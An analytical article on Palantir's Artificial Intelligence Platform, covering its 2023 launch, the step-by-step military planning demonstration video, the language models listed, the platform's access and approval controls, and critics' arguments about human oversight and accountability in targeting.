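# Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform: the 2023 launch and the military demonstration

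## Why Palantir added language models to its software in 2023

Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP) is software that lets large language models read an organisation's data and trigger actions inside Gotham and Foundry, the two main products of the American company Palantir Technologies. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on huge amounts of text that produces answers by predicting what comes next; ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. Palantir announced AIP in April 2023 and later that month released a video in which an operator plans an attack on enemy armour by typing to a chat assistant. The company also offered AIP to insurers and manufacturers, but its chief executive, Alex Karp, introduced it with questions from a battlefield and defended it as part of an arms race.

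### What Palantir sold before AIP

Karp, the investor Peter Thiel and others founded Palantir in 2003. They concentrated at first on government work in the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and planned to sell tools for analysis. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer and thirteenth employee, recalled in Stratechery's *An Interview with Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar* (2023) that customers claimed to have their data in order when it was "a complete mess". So Palantir first built software to join the data up, and this became the more valuable part of the business.

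Gotham, the older product, serves military and intelligence users. It combines satellite images, video, written reports and sensor readings into one picture that staff can use to plan their next steps. Foundry began as a product for companies and grew into a general data platform that government bodies also buy. Airbus, for example, built a service on Foundry through which about 150 airlines exchange information with the people who design and repair their aircraft. By 2023 Sankar was describing Gotham as sitting on top of Foundry.

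Just before the launch, Palantir's government and commercial businesses were close in size. Palantir (2023) reported revenue of $525 million for January to March of that year, $289 million from governments and $236 million from companies.

Both products rely on what Palantir calls the Ontology, a model of an organisation as objects, the links between them and the actions that people may take on them. Palantir's documentation page *Core concepts* compares the Ontology with ordinary tables of data. An object type corresponds to a table, a single object to a row, a property to a column, and a link to a join between two tables. An action type, which has no counterpart in the comparison, defines a set of changes that a user can make at once and any side effects that follow when the user submits them.

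An army might keep one list of its own units, another of ammunition stocks and a third of reported enemy vehicles. In an ontology, each unit and each reported tank becomes an object. A unit's position and its stock of anti-tank missiles are properties of its object, and a link connects each tank to the unit responsible for the area it is in. An action called "assign unit to target" might change the unit's status from available to assigned, add a link between the unit and the tank, and send an order to another system. Palantir's *The Ontology system* calls the objects "nouns" and the actions "verbs", and names reconnaissance and target selection among the military processes that an ontology can support.

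Before 2023, a staff officer who wanted to know which units could attack that tank had to know which object type to open in the software, which filters to set and how to sort the result. The language model takes over these steps. Sankar told Stratechery that the model replaces "what the human was doing when they were using your software", not the software or the person.

LLMs hallucinate, meaning that they present false statements as fact. If an officer asks a model directly how many missiles a unit holds, the model may invent a number. Sankar therefore distinguished between asking a model to answer a question and asking it to write the query that will find the answer. With the second method, the model turns the officer's question into a formal search, conventional software runs that search over the stored data, and the number comes from the database. This keeps the model from inventing the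 number, but it can still misread the question and write the wrong search. The officer would then get an accurate answer to a different question.

Ted Mabrey, who ran Palantir's commercial business and joined Sankar in the interview, thought better search was "low hanging fruit". He wanted models to take actions, such as calling an existing planning tool, working out a reallocation of orders, and carrying it out under conditions set by the customer. Palantir's current *Platform overview* has the same emphasis, describing AIP as the product that "connects generative AI to operations". Mabrey also called chat "such a limiting interface for this technology", although Palantir had just become known in the field through a video of a chat window.

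The interviewer, Ben Thompson, pointed out that Palantir had introduced an LLM product about six months after ChatGPT. Sankar replied that the hard part already existed. He said an insurance company had built an agent (a model that carries out a task in several steps) in two days to recover the cost of claims from third parties, then added that a fairer figure was four years of setting up and running the ontology, plus two days. That is decent evidence that AIP was more than a hastily added chatbot. It also means that a customer who has not already done the ontology work should not expect to build an agent that quickly. Mabrey gave a more commercial reason. He said chief executives had been frightened by the new technology and now thought they needed it to survive, and he found that market "very compelling".

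### The launch, April and May 2023

Karp announced AIP on Friday 7 April 2023 in a letter, "Our New Platform". *Palantir CEO comments on applying AI to warfare* (Savitz, 2023) quoted the letter's promise that the product would come out "shortly". Karp imagined an intelligence analyst in an allied European country asking the system which special forces units were nearest to enemy tanks and still had enough Javelins, a portable anti-tank missile, to attack. The analyst would also ask which of the tanks were the most vulnerable.

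The Ontology suits the first question. Once somebody has decided how many missiles are enough, the software filters units by missile stock and sorts them by distance. The second question is harder because no table has a column for vulnerability. Unless specialists have already built a model that estimates it from terrain, armour and air cover, the LLM has to improvise an estimate. Karp presented the two questions together, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, found both plausible. He wrote in *Import AI 330*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, that such uses follow from pairing recent LLMs with the data infrastructure that Palantir had spent years installing. He also quoted Karp's larger ambition that hundreds of thousands and even millions of people would work with datasets that had until then been "functionally invisible to most people".

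Twelve days after the letter, Sankar was more careful in his *Testimony Before the Senate Armed Services Subcommittee on Cybersecurity* (Sankar, 2023). He separated what language models already did well from what they might do later. The uses he described as "already proving valuable" were all commercial: help with writing code, quick prototyping of operational applications, and document search by meaning rather than exact words. He listed wargaming, "creative assistants for operational planning" and faster assessment of battle damage as future applications. He added that many uses would need classified models trained on the Defense Department's own data.

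He also told the senators that the department based the great majority of its operational and strategic decisions on scattered PowerPoint presentations, emails and documents. Many of its offices, he said, would have to overhaul their data before they could use advanced AI at all, and it was a mistake to think of AI as a plug-and-play tool. A supplier of data infrastructure has every reason to say this, but it is consistent with the four years in the insurance story.

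Palantir released the military video on 25 April, according to SAN's *New AI platform can create military battle plans using classified networks*. In it, the assistant suggests reconnaissance and then ways to deal with the enemy force. This is operational planning, which Sankar had listed as a future use in his testimony six days earlier. He gave no indication that soldiers were already using language models this way, so the video probably shows what Palantir meant to sell.

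Palantir published its quarterly results on Monday 8 May. Karp told shareholders that demand for AIP was "without precedent" and that a first version would go to selected customers that month. Bloomberg's *Palantir Gains After Posting Rosy Forecast, Touting Demand for AI Tools* (2023) quoted him on "hundreds of conversations" with potential partners, and reported that the shares rose as much as 20% in the first minutes of trading after the results. By early Tuesday the gain had reached as much as 21%, according to Fortune's *Peter Thiel’s Palantir is seeing ‘unprecedented’ demand for its military A.I.*. On the call with analysts, Karp spoke of "a weapon that will allow you to win". The company's other example that week was civilian, a manufacturer rearranging its orders before a hurricane.

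It is hard to tell how much of the jump in Palantir's share price was due to AIP, because investors had other reasons to buy. On the same afternoon, Palantir forecast a larger adjusted operating profit for the year than analysts had expected and reported its first quarter of positive operating income under standard accounting rules. Demand for AIP also consisted only of requests for meetings so far, and Palantir was still negotiating prices and terms. Its revenue forecast for the next quarter, $528 million to $532 million, was only about 1% above revenue for the quarter just ended.

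Dina (2026), in *Palantir's US commercial revenue tops government for the first time*, reported total revenue of $2.31 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than four times the figure at launch. Although Karp had introduced AIP with a military example, sales to American companies grew faster over that period than sales to the US government. Quarterly sales to companies rose about ninefold, from $107 million to $984 million, and those to the government about fourfold, from $230 million to $953 million. These totals cover all of Palantir's software, so they don't show what AIP alone earned. Fortune (2026) still listed the US Army, other branches of the Pentagon and allied forces among the customers.

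### Karp's case for building it, and the first replies

Karp publicly justified AIP on strategic grounds. In the weeks before his April letter, many technologists signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in developing more powerful AI. Karp conceded that the risks to individual rights, and perhaps to physical safety, were "significant and apparent to most", as Savitz quoted him. But he rejected the pause, writing that others could debate the merits while Palantir would "not stand still while our adversaries move ahead".

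In his May letter, Palantir's CEO wrote that how far democracies restrict AI systems would depend on whether the software industry could build guardrails that constrain the systems while harnessing their power (quoted in The Stack, *Palantir's CEO*, 2023). He added that undemocratic regimes would not let such moral considerations hold them back.

The full version, *Our Oppenheimer Moment* (Karp, 2023), appeared in the New York Times in July. Karp conceded that even the people who build language models do not know how or why they work, and that joining weapons to increasingly autonomous software "necessarily brings risks". But he argued that adversaries will go ahead whatever the democracies decide. Drawing on the Cold War game theorist Thomas Schelling, he wrote that negotiation with an adversary often rests on a credible threat of force, which in this century will depend on software. He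 therefore thought that a democracy that holds back loses bargaining power without becoming safer. He wanted democracies to build the weapons software and, at the same time, the technical and legal barriers that stop AI programs from connecting themselves to power grids, defence networks and air traffic control.

The two parts of this argument are in some tension. AIP exists to connect language models to defence and intelligence data, which fits Karp's position only if it does not connect them "autonomously", the word he used for the connections he wanted to prevent. And if rivals' speed is the reason to hurry, any guardrail that slows the work is a disadvantage. Sankar testified that ethical AI "goes hand-in-hand with effective AI", which would mean there is no such disadvantage, but he offered this as a principle and gave no example to support it.

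The premise about adversaries is thinly supported too. Karp's essay does not describe any rival's military AI programme, and Sankar named China but gave no details. Sankar's main evidence came from Ukraine, which he visited in February 2023. He saw its armed forces adopt new software in days or weeks, a process that can take years in the United States. This supports the view that software matters in war and that a government can buy it quickly, but it is little evidence about language models and none about what America's opponents were doing with them.

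Clark reached a conclusion close to Karp's without sharing his enthusiasm. He argued that winning or losing a war is existential for a state, and that states are unlikely to slow down when their existence is at stake, so talk of a pause will not stop them if AI makes war more effective. His forecast applies equally to the United States, China and Russia. He was predicting how states behave, not recommending it, so someone who dreads an arms race could accept his argument and conclude that governments need a treaty. The forecast also depends on AI making war more effective. In the spring of 2023 nobody had publicly shown that a language model did this for an army, and Palantir's own technology chief had just said that the main military uses lay in the future.

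Meyer (2023), in *Palantir's Alex Karp promotes the A.I. military-industrial complex*, answered the July essay in Fortune the day after it ran in print. He warned readers about self-interest. Karp sells to the military, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google who also opposed a pause, had a venture firm with money in a military AI company. Karp had declared that Palantir "has a stake in this debate" and called its interests and the country's "fundamentally aligned". A declared interest does not make an argument false, but it is a reason to want the facts from somebody else. Meyer wrote that China's progress might justify drawing the technology industry and the armed forces together, but if so "the knockout evidence isn't public". Military programmes are secret, so the lack of public proof does not count for much against Karp, though it meant his readers had to take the central premise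 on trust.

Meyer also worried about US allies. Donald Trump's first presidency had made the United States look unreliable to some of them, and Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance had outraged them even under Barack Obama. A technology firm that ties itself to the US military shares any distrust the US government earns abroad. This mattered to Palantir because about 36% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2023 came from outside the United States.

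None of this changed the company's position. Sankar had told the senators in April 2023 that the technology industry owed a debt to the American people, and Karp wrote in July that Silicon Valley's engineers "would do well to understand that debt". Three years later, *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Palantir was still making this argument, now saying the industry owed the country "a moral debt".

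## What the April 2023 military video showed, step by step

Palantir's military video lasts more than seven minutes and has two halves. In the first, an operator uses the AIP Assistant, the platform's chat window, to respond to an enemy force. The second shows an administrator's settings. Vice's *Palantir Demos AI to Fight Wars* quotes parts of the narration, and AI News (2023) lists the operator's main prompts in order. Together they give a fair idea of the script.

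### The scenario

The narrator describes the user as a "military operator responsible for monitoring activity within eastern Europe". An alert on the screen reports that military equipment is massing in a field 30 km from friendly forces. *Battlefield Chat*, an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, instead describes the enemy as moving into friendly territory, which would make an attack much easier to justify. AI News mentions only the distance, and neither account makes clear whether the two sides are already at war.

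The operator types "Show me more details". A satellite image appears, and an object-detection model, which is trained to find and label things in pictures, locates a tank in it, according to *Battlefield Chat*. The operator then asks which enemy units are in the region. The assistant guesses that there is an armoured battalion, based on the pattern of equipment, according to NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests*, a summary of a WIRED article from March 2026. Such a battalion normally has dozens of vehicles, far more than the one tank the vision model has found.

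Next the operator asks for new imagery at a resolution of one metre or better. At one metre, a tank's hull is only about seven pixels long, which is enough to show that a vehicle is there but hardly enough to identify the model. *The Datafication of War* (Croft, 2025) describes the assistant offering two options, sending a drone or waiting for a satellite to pass over. The operator picks the drone, an MQ-9 Reaper, and its video shows a T-80, a Soviet-designed tank. SAN credited the assistant with the idea of the flight, while Vice credited the operator. Both are partly right, since the operator asked for better pictures and the assistant proposed how to get them.

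The operator now types, "Generate three courses of action to target this enemy equipment". In military usage, a course of action is one of several possible plans that staff present to a commander. The assistant lists an attack by an F-16 fighter, long-range artillery fire, and a ground team with Javelin missiles. The operator has the software send all three up the chain of command, and the commander chooses the ground team. None of these accounts includes the commander's reasons. The choice isn't obvious. A Javelin has a range of only a few kilometres, so the soldiers would have to travel most of the way to the tank.

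Once the plan is chosen, the user asks the assistant to analyse the battlefield for a platoon-size unit and a Stryker, an eight-wheeled armoured troop carrier, and the software produces a route. The user also asks how many Javelins "Team Omega" has and, in another prompt, assigns jammers to the enemy's communications. The assistant then summarises the plan, and the team sets off.

The video never quite makes clear what the team is going to attack. The alert concerns massed equipment, the assistant's estimate is a battalion, and one T-80 is identified in the drone video. The prompt for attack plans refers only to "this enemy equipment". Sending a platoon with Javelins against one tank would be reasonable, but a battalion would badly outnumber it.

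### Which part of the system does the work

The narrator credits most of these steps to AIP as a whole, but they require several kinds of software. *Battlefield Chat* distinguishes the object-detection model from the chatbot. The other entries in the third column below are inferences from what each task requires and how Palantir describes the Ontology.

| Step | Who starts it | What probably produces the result | What the person sees |
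|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Software | Detection model scanning satellite or radar images | Warning of equipment 30 km from friendly forces |
| Closer look | Operator | Object-detection model | Satellite image showing a tank |
| Guess at the unit | Operator | Language model, using data on equipment | "Armoured battalion" |
| Reconnaissance | Operator | Language model drafts the request; conventional software passes it on | Drone video of a T-80 |
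| Attack options | Operator | Language model, using data on units and weapons | Aircraft, artillery or ground team |
| Choice of plan | Operator forwards the options | Commander | The same three options |
| Terrain and route | Operator | Mapping and route-planning tool | A route to the tank |
| Missile count | Operator | Database search that the language model writes | Team Omega's stock of Javelins |
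| Jamming | Commander | Planning tool that matches jammers to targets | Jammers assigned to targets |
| Final order | Probably the commander | A person, after the language model's summary | Summary of the plan |

Each component can fail in its own way. Even with a correct search, the missile count is right only if somebody has kept Team Omega's record up to date. The guess at the unit is less reliable, because the model has to infer an answer that no database contains. The route's reliability depends on whether a conventional mapping tool drew it or the language model did so unaided. *Battlefield Chat* warned that language models of the time "confidently provide unworkable directions" and fail at basic maths, which is a good reason to leave the route to a mapping tool.

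The alert deserves more attention than it got in 2023, because it is the only step nobody requests and it determines what the operator looks at for the rest of the video. If the detection model misses a column of tanks, no alert appears and the operator has no reason to ask about the tanks. AI also flags objects in images in the Maven Smart System, the command and targeting software Palantir built for the Pentagon, but CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that human analysts remain responsible for checking the labels. The accounts of the 2023 video do not mention an analyst checking the images before the alert reaches the operator.

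### Where people decide

People make six decisions, not counting simple requests for information. The operator decides to send the drone, to ask for ways of attacking, and to forward the options. The commander chooses the ground team and orders the jamming. Someone, presumably the commander, then sends the team out. TheTechOasis' *Palantir just showed off an AI that can go to war* lists this last step but doesn't name the person responsible. The newsletter put its account under the heading "Fully-automated warfare", but by its own description, everything the assistant does follows from a human request.

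The operator has the better view of the evidence, having seen the satellite image and the drone's video. AI News reports that every answer also keeps links to the underlying data records. An operator could use the link to check the missile count against the stock record in a few seconds. Checking the armoured battalion would take longer, because the linked records could show which vehicles the model had counted but not whether they belonged to one battalion.

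The commander chooses among three options that the assistant wrote. All three are attacks, because the operator had asked for ways to "target" the equipment. The list doesn't include continuing to watch the field, moving friendly troops or issuing a warning. A commander could reject the whole list and ask for something else, but in the video the commander picks one. The descriptions by Vice, AI News and *Battlefield Chat* don't mention any estimate of the danger to civilians or of the chance that the identification is wrong, both of which a real commander would want before approving an attack.

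Accounts of the jamming differ. In *Battlefield Chat*, the commander orders an electronic warfare specialist to do it, while in TheTechOasis the assistant does it at the commander's request. Both can be true if the specialist uses the assistant to carry out the order. The prompt asks for jammers against each of the "validated high-priority communications targets". In military targeting, validation means checking that a target serves the commander's aims and that forces may lawfully attack it. Somebody should therefore have checked these targets already, but none of these accounts includes that step, so the list of six may leave out an important human decision.

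### The administrator's view and the three models

The second half of the video shows the AIP Control Panel, where an administrator decides which models the organisation uses and what information and tools they may access. The narrator presents these settings as part of Palantir's promise to keep the models under control. Devitt (2022), in *Bad, mad, and cooked*, a chapter on moral responsibility in military teams that include AI, describes a "content protection" tab with obscure acronyms and a "validation" option. Devitt found no explanation of that option in Palantir's public material. The option might check the format of an answer, compare the answer with a source or require a person's approval, and each of these checks would offer very different protection.

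The panel has a page called "Language Models", according to Thompson (2026), in *Integrated AI*, and it lists three:

- FLAN-T5 XL, from Google, with 3 billion parameters
- Dolly-v2-12b, from the data company Databricks, with 12 billion
- GPT-NeoX-20B, from the research group EleutherAI, with 20 billion, in a fine-tuned version

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. A model with more of them is usually more capable, although its training data matter too. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, and Palantir did not specify which examples it used. All three models were open, meaning Palantir could download them and run them on its own or a customer's computers. This was practical because the models were small. At the usual two bytes per parameter, even the largest needs about 40 gigabytes of memory, which a single high-end AI chip could provide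 in 2023. Running models locally suits a classified network that has no connection to the public internet.

None of the three is GPT-4, the OpenAI model that many readers would have known through ChatGPT. The headline of 80 Level's *Palantir's AI Powered by GPT-4 Enables Planning of Defense and War Strategies* was misleading. The article gives GPT-4 only as an example of a model that AIP could integrate, as does Engadget's *Palantir shows off an AI that can go to war*, which also names Google's BERT. BERT is an odd example because it is mainly used to classify and search text and can't hold a conversation. Thompson reports that Palantir connected GPT-4 and other commercial models to AIP in this period, so a customer might have used GPT-4, but nothing in the video suggested that GPT-4 was planning the attack. Vice described GPT-NeoX-20B as an open alternative to GPT-3, GPT-4's predecessor.

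NDTV made a similar mix-up in 2026. Its summary describes Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, suggesting the enemy unit and generating the responses, in a sequence that closely matches the 2023 video. But Anthropic did not announce that Claude would become part of this software until November 2024, 19 months after Palantir released the video.

The list of models doesn't show which one wrote the assistant's replies. Thompson points out that other models may have been available but not shown on the page. Palantir could also have written the replies in advance, as companies sometimes do for demonstrations.

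By November 2025, the menu of models in a NATO demonstration of Palantir's software included OpenAI's GPT-5 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, 20 times as many as GPT-NeoX-20B. Maverick uses only a fraction of them for each word, so the ratio exaggerates the difference in computation. Newer models have since overtaken these. The gap in ability is easier to see in mathematics. *Battlefield Chat* raised the concern that the models of 2023 failed at basic sums, whereas Thompson notes that people now use models from the GPT-5 generation to solve problems left open by Paul Erdős.

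Thompson also argues that the software around the models, including the Ontology and the connections to data, stayed roughly the same from 2023 to 2026. If so, the video is still a useful guide to how AIP divides up the work, though the weaknesses of its three models are a poor basis for judging how well a current version would perform.

### The video as evidence

Palantir invented the scenario and chose what to show, so the video is weak evidence that the product worked. It is also weak evidence of how quickly the product can produce a plan, because an editor can cut out the waiting.

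Nothing goes wrong in the scenario. The alert leads to a real tank, the drone gets a clear view, and the commander accepts one of the assistant's options. The operator never rejects an answer. Engadget noticed that Palantir did not explain how it would stop the models from hallucinating facts, and Devitt found no clear guidance on how operators could verify what the model told them. The narrator says the job takes a deep understanding of "military doctrine, logistics and battle dynamics". An operator with that knowledge might well spot a bad plan, but the video doesn't include one.

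One correct alert is also very little evidence of how often alerts are correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detection model scans 10,000 fields, ten of which contain tanks. It finds nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in a hundred of the other fields. The operator receives about 109 alerts, of which only nine are correct. Palantir could make an impressive video from any of those nine. To judge the system, a buyer would also need to know about the hundred or so false alerts and the tank it missed.

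Testing the planning would require comparing people who use the software with people who don't. In a similar experiment described in Small Wars Journal, 14 students analysed a military mission by the usual methods while two others built AI agents for the task on Palantir's Vantage platform. This is closer to a real test than anything in the video, but with only one team on each side, it would be hard to separate the effect of the software from the students' abilities.

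## What Palantir promised about human control, and what critics answered

The narrator of the 2023 video made three promises about control, which appear in Engadget's account as "key pillars". AIP would run on classified networks and on "devices on the tactical edge", the computers that troops use in the field. Customers would decide what each language model could see and do, and "industry-leading guardrails" would stop the system from taking unauthorised actions. The narrator also promised a secure digital record of each operation, one of the features described as "crucial for mitigating significant legal, regulatory, and ethical risks" in a passage quoted by Vice.

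These promises cover what a model may read and do, but not whether its advice is right, so a model can stay within its permissions and still recommend a terrible plan.

Palantir now publishes detailed documentation for Foundry and AIP, although its military customers' settings are secret. The documentation is enough to illustrate what might happen when an operator types the video's prompt, "Generate three courses of action to target this enemy equipment".

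### What the model may read

The assistant looks up data with the operator's permissions, so operators cannot use it to reach records they could not open themselves, according to Palantir's *Access control propagation*. The person who builds the assistant can narrow its access further with the object query tool, which, according to Palantir's *Tools*, specifies the object types the model may search. For attack plans, the list might include enemy vehicles, friendly units and weapon stocks, but not soldiers' medical records.

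Markings are stricter. A marking is a label on data, such as "personal information", and a user needs access to every marking on a file to open it. Palantir's *Markings* explains that anything derived from a marked file inherits the label unless someone authorized removes it. Armies also need classification levels, such as Secret and Top Secret, and rules on which allies may see a file. Foundry has controls for these, but Palantir's *Classification-based Access Controls* notes that they are off by default and that Palantir must help configure them.

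The difference between a marking and an ordinary filter matters once a language model starts writing. Suppose a filter lets the operator, but not most of the staff, see the position of a special forces team. The model reads the position and mentions it in one of its three plans. The filter restricted access only to the original data, so anyone who can open the plan can now see where the team is. Palantir recommends a marking when the protection must extend to a model's output, but a strict marking may lock out the soldiers who need the plan.

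Restricting the model's access to data can also make its advice worse. If the operator can't access the special forces team's position, the model can't either, and it might propose artillery fire on a field where the team is hiding. The answer wouldn't show that information was missing, so only an officer with wider access could catch the mistake. Tight access control therefore makes human review more important.

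### What the model may do

Writing three plans does not change the customer's data. The controls on actions start to matter when the operator sends the plans to the commander or the commander assigns a unit to the target. The model can take part in these steps only through the actions and other tools the builder has given it.

Each action can carry conditions, which Palantir calls submission criteria. Palantir's *Submission criteria* gives the example of an airline that lets only flight controllers change the aircraft on a flight, and only to one that is in service. An army could require that the user is a commander, the unit is available and the target has passed validation. If any condition fails, the software blocks the action, regardless of what the model writes. Palantir used to call these conditions "validations", so the unexplained "validation" option in the video's control panel may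 have referred to them.

Conditions of this kind rely on stored records, so if somebody has wrongly entered the target as validated, the action goes through. Palantir's *Permissions* also warns builders that the configuration page for an action does not display the permissions on the data it changes, so they have to check those separately. An action can succeed even if its notification fails, so the database might list a platoon as assigned to a tank before the platoon's officers have heard about the assignment.

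The builder also chooses whether the model's actions run automatically or wait for the user to confirm them. A reply in the forum thread *How does an Action Type Tool work in Palantir AIP?* explains that, in the manual setting, the model fills in the form and the user can correct it before approving. In workflows that start without a prompt, the builder can similarly have a change applied at once or held as a proposal. Palantir's *AIP Logic integration with Automate* advises customers to hold "consequential or ambiguous actions", which would include an attack. But a proposal stays visible for only 24 hours, and only to the user who created the automation, so an army would need another way to pass it up the chain of command.

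Customers can choose whether AIP requires human review. Palantir's *AI ethics and governance* refers to "mandatory human oversight mechanisms", while its *AIP architecture* advertises workflows that combine human review with "entirely autonomous operations". These descriptions are compatible because the software can enforce a review when the customer requires one.

Palantir presents checkpoints as a way to make people sign off on critical decisions that AI suggests. According to Palantir's *Checkpoints*, a checkpoint interrupts the user, asks for a reason and stores the answer for later review. This might make a commander stop and think. However, the 60 types listed in *Checkpoint types* mostly cover exports, software builds and changes to access, and none covers an ordinary Ontology action such as assigning a unit. An army would probably have to build the request for a reason into the action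 itself. Customers can also exempt any number of users and groups from checkpoints, according to *Configure checkpoints*.

The audit log is the "secure digital record" from the video. It stores who did what, when and where. According to Palantir's *Audit logs*, an entry usually becomes available after about 15 minutes, so the log is useful for investigating an attack but too late to prevent one. Palantir does not usually attribute actions taken solely by non-human accounts to any organisation, so they can be missing from the log that a customer exports. An army that let software act on its own would need to make sure it could still retrieve those entries.

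### Whether the advice is right

Vice objected that Palantir had no answer to hallucination beyond "frameworks" and "guardrails", and Engadget made much the same complaint. Palantir's best reply came from Sankar, who said in 2023 that a search of the customer's own data can supply facts such as missile counts. But Palantir's *Getting started* explains that a chatbot can answer from its model and instructions alone, and that the builder has to connect it to company data. A model can also combine correct facts into a bad plan.

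Palantir also sells a way to test for this, called *AIP Evals*. The customer writes sample inputs and expected results, runs the inputs through the model several times and compares the scores. Repeated runs matter because the same prompt can produce a good plan on one run and a poor one on the next. *[Guide] Writing Effective Evals*, on Palantir's developer forum, separates fixed checks from tests in which another language model grades the answer.

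For the three courses of action, a fixed check could confirm that every unit in the plan exists, that the missile count matches the record and that the target is within range. A second model could judge whether the text sticks to the supplied data, though it might miss the same errors as the first. Neither test would show that the ground team is a better choice than the artillery. To find that out, an army would need to have experienced officers grade many plans, or have units try them out in exercises. The guide recommends starting with a small set of tests and improving it later, which is a poor standard for a tool that proposes attacks, though sensible for one that summarises documents.

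Vice's criticism is weaker now than it was in 2023, because Palantir documents tools for finding errors. But the documentation doesn't include test results showing the error rate for military plans.

| Control | What it governs | What the customer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| User permissions | Reading and acting | Give each user the right access |
| Markings | Reading | Create and apply them; derived data then inherits them |
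| Secret and Top Secret controls | Reading | Have them enabled and configured with Palantir |
| Submission criteria | Acting | Write the conditions for each action |
| Confirmation or held proposals | Acting | Choose them over automatic execution |
| Checkpoints | Mostly exports and access changes | Choose the triggers, questions and exemptions |
| Audit logs | Investigation afterwards | Monitor the logs that Palantir creates |
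| AIP Evals | Quality of answers | Write the tests and decide what counts as a pass |

### What human approval is worth

Vice mainly objected that the people in the video do little more than ask the chatbot questions and approve its answers. Engadget thought the operator just agreed with the chatbot. That is slightly unfair, since the commander picks one of three options and could refuse them all. In his *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, Karp (2023) told senators that AI should "empower, not replace, human decision-making" and that using it in defence made human oversight more necessary. Palantir (2025) likewise wrote that its software ensures that "the relevant subject matter experts ultimately make these highly consequential decisions".

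Military leaders make the same promise. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper as saying that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Critics can accept this and still object, because they are concerned with what happens before the final decision. An article in *Small Wars Journal* argues that such systems influence which targets seem urgent and which plans seem feasible before a commander chooses anything. The video's list of three attacks is an example of this influence.

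Human review also works only if the reviewer is willing to disagree. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for it with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among people with a little knowledge, then levelled off among those who knew the most.

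If the same pattern holds for officers, a short introductory course on AI could leave them more trusting of it than no course would. But the participants were members of the public, and recognising an aircraft is much simpler than judging a written plan. A commander may also know enough about tactics to spot a mistake without knowing anything about AI.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model drafts 1,000 plans and 50 contain a serious mistake. A commander who checks carefully and catches four out of five of the faulty plans lets 10 through, while one who approves everything lets through all 50. Both satisfy a rule that a human must approve each plan. An audit log could help distinguish them, because it would show whether a commander approved plans within seconds and never rejected one. An army could also plant faulty plans in an exercise and count how many its commanders catch.

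In its 2023 submission to the White House, *Response to the Office of Science and Technology Policy “Request for Information”*, Palantir called for humans to check a system's outputs and "verify the basis" for them before critical decisions, which is stricter than a click of approval. The operator in the video could follow links to the underlying records, but accounts of the video do not describe anyone doing so, so by Palantir's own standard the video left out an important step.

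In the briefing for the campaign group Drone Wars UK, Croft argues that reducing combatants to data points denies their humanity and lowers the threshold for violence. Careful checking would not remove this moral objection. Vice raised a similar worry about drones, which already let people kill from far away.

The best answer to the critics is that better information can save lives. Palantir told the White House that AI could reduce targeting errors and improve investigations of possible breaches of the laws of war. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir targeting application whose optional AI searches reports for signs of civilians nearby.

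Croft and Palantir could both be right. If software cut civilian deaths per attack by a third but also made attacks so easy to order that their number doubled, total civilian deaths would rise by a third. Knowing which effect is larger would require figures on both the number of attacks and the number of civilians killed.

### Who is responsible for how customers use AIP

In May 2023, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks companies' effects on human rights, discussed the video in *The application of generative AI to warfare raises human rights concerns*. It warned that armies might rely on biased or inaccurate answers for "life-or-death decisions", with little clarity about who would be accountable or how victims could obtain a remedy. Some of its concerns were about autonomous weapons rather than assistants that propose plans to a commander, but the concern about wrong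 answers applies to both.

Palantir replied on 25 May by citing its approach to AI ethics. In the passages published as *Palantir response to the use of generative AI in conflict contexts* (2023), it described AI as "a tool among other tools of varying sophistication" and accepted that companies that supply technology for the use of force must confront the ethical questions it raises. Those passages do not explain how anyone would find or correct a model's mistakes.

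The idea behind the reply, that the whole system should be judged, is still reasonable. A model that is wrong one time in twenty may be safe where competent people check its work and dangerous where nobody does. Judging the whole system is also the first of seven principles in Palantir's *AIP security and privacy*. Under five of the others, developers should acknowledge technology's limits, follow sound data science, keep AI accountable and oriented towards humans, involve people from different fields, and pay attention to governance and culture. The boldest is "Don't solve problems that shouldn't be solved", but the list gives no example of one.

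One drawback of judging the whole system is that many people share responsibility for it. If an attack plan is wrong, the fault could lie with the commander, the operator, the builder who configured the assistant, Palantir or the model's developer. In its White House submission, Palantir lists unclear responsibility as a risk and recommends investment in "foundational platforms for AI", along with tools for governance and security. Palantir sells roughly these products. Such software can record who approved a plan, but military law and the chain of command determine who answers for it.

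Two years later, *As Palantir's Role in Government Grows* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, challenged how Palantir described its role. In a 2020 blog post, the company had called itself "a data processor, not a data controller". In data protection law, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The center argued that Palantir could not use this distinction to disclaim responsibility, because the company's human rights policy endorses United Nations principles that require companies to identify and address harm they contribute to. It asked Palantir to assess human rights risks before and during contracts, write limits on use into the contracts, monitor what customers do, and publish information about high-risk work.

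NYU Stern was writing about American government databases, but its argument applies at least as strongly to war. Palantir's position also has some force in war. An elected government is accountable to voters for its wars in a way that a software company is not, and few people would want a supplier to veto individual targets. A supplier may also be unable to see what a customer does on a classified network. But it can still decide whom to sell to and on what terms, and Palantir helps configure the controls on classified data, so it is involved in how its software is used.

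Palantir claims to use some of this influence. Its April 2025 letter to the Resource Centre, written before NYU Stern's article, lists privacy protections in its products, risk reviews before work with a customer begins, further reviews of new uses, and responses to concerns about misuse. It also mentions red lines on the work it will accept. These measures overlap with NYU Stern's requests, but outsiders cannot check how often Palantir has turned down a customer or stopped a project.

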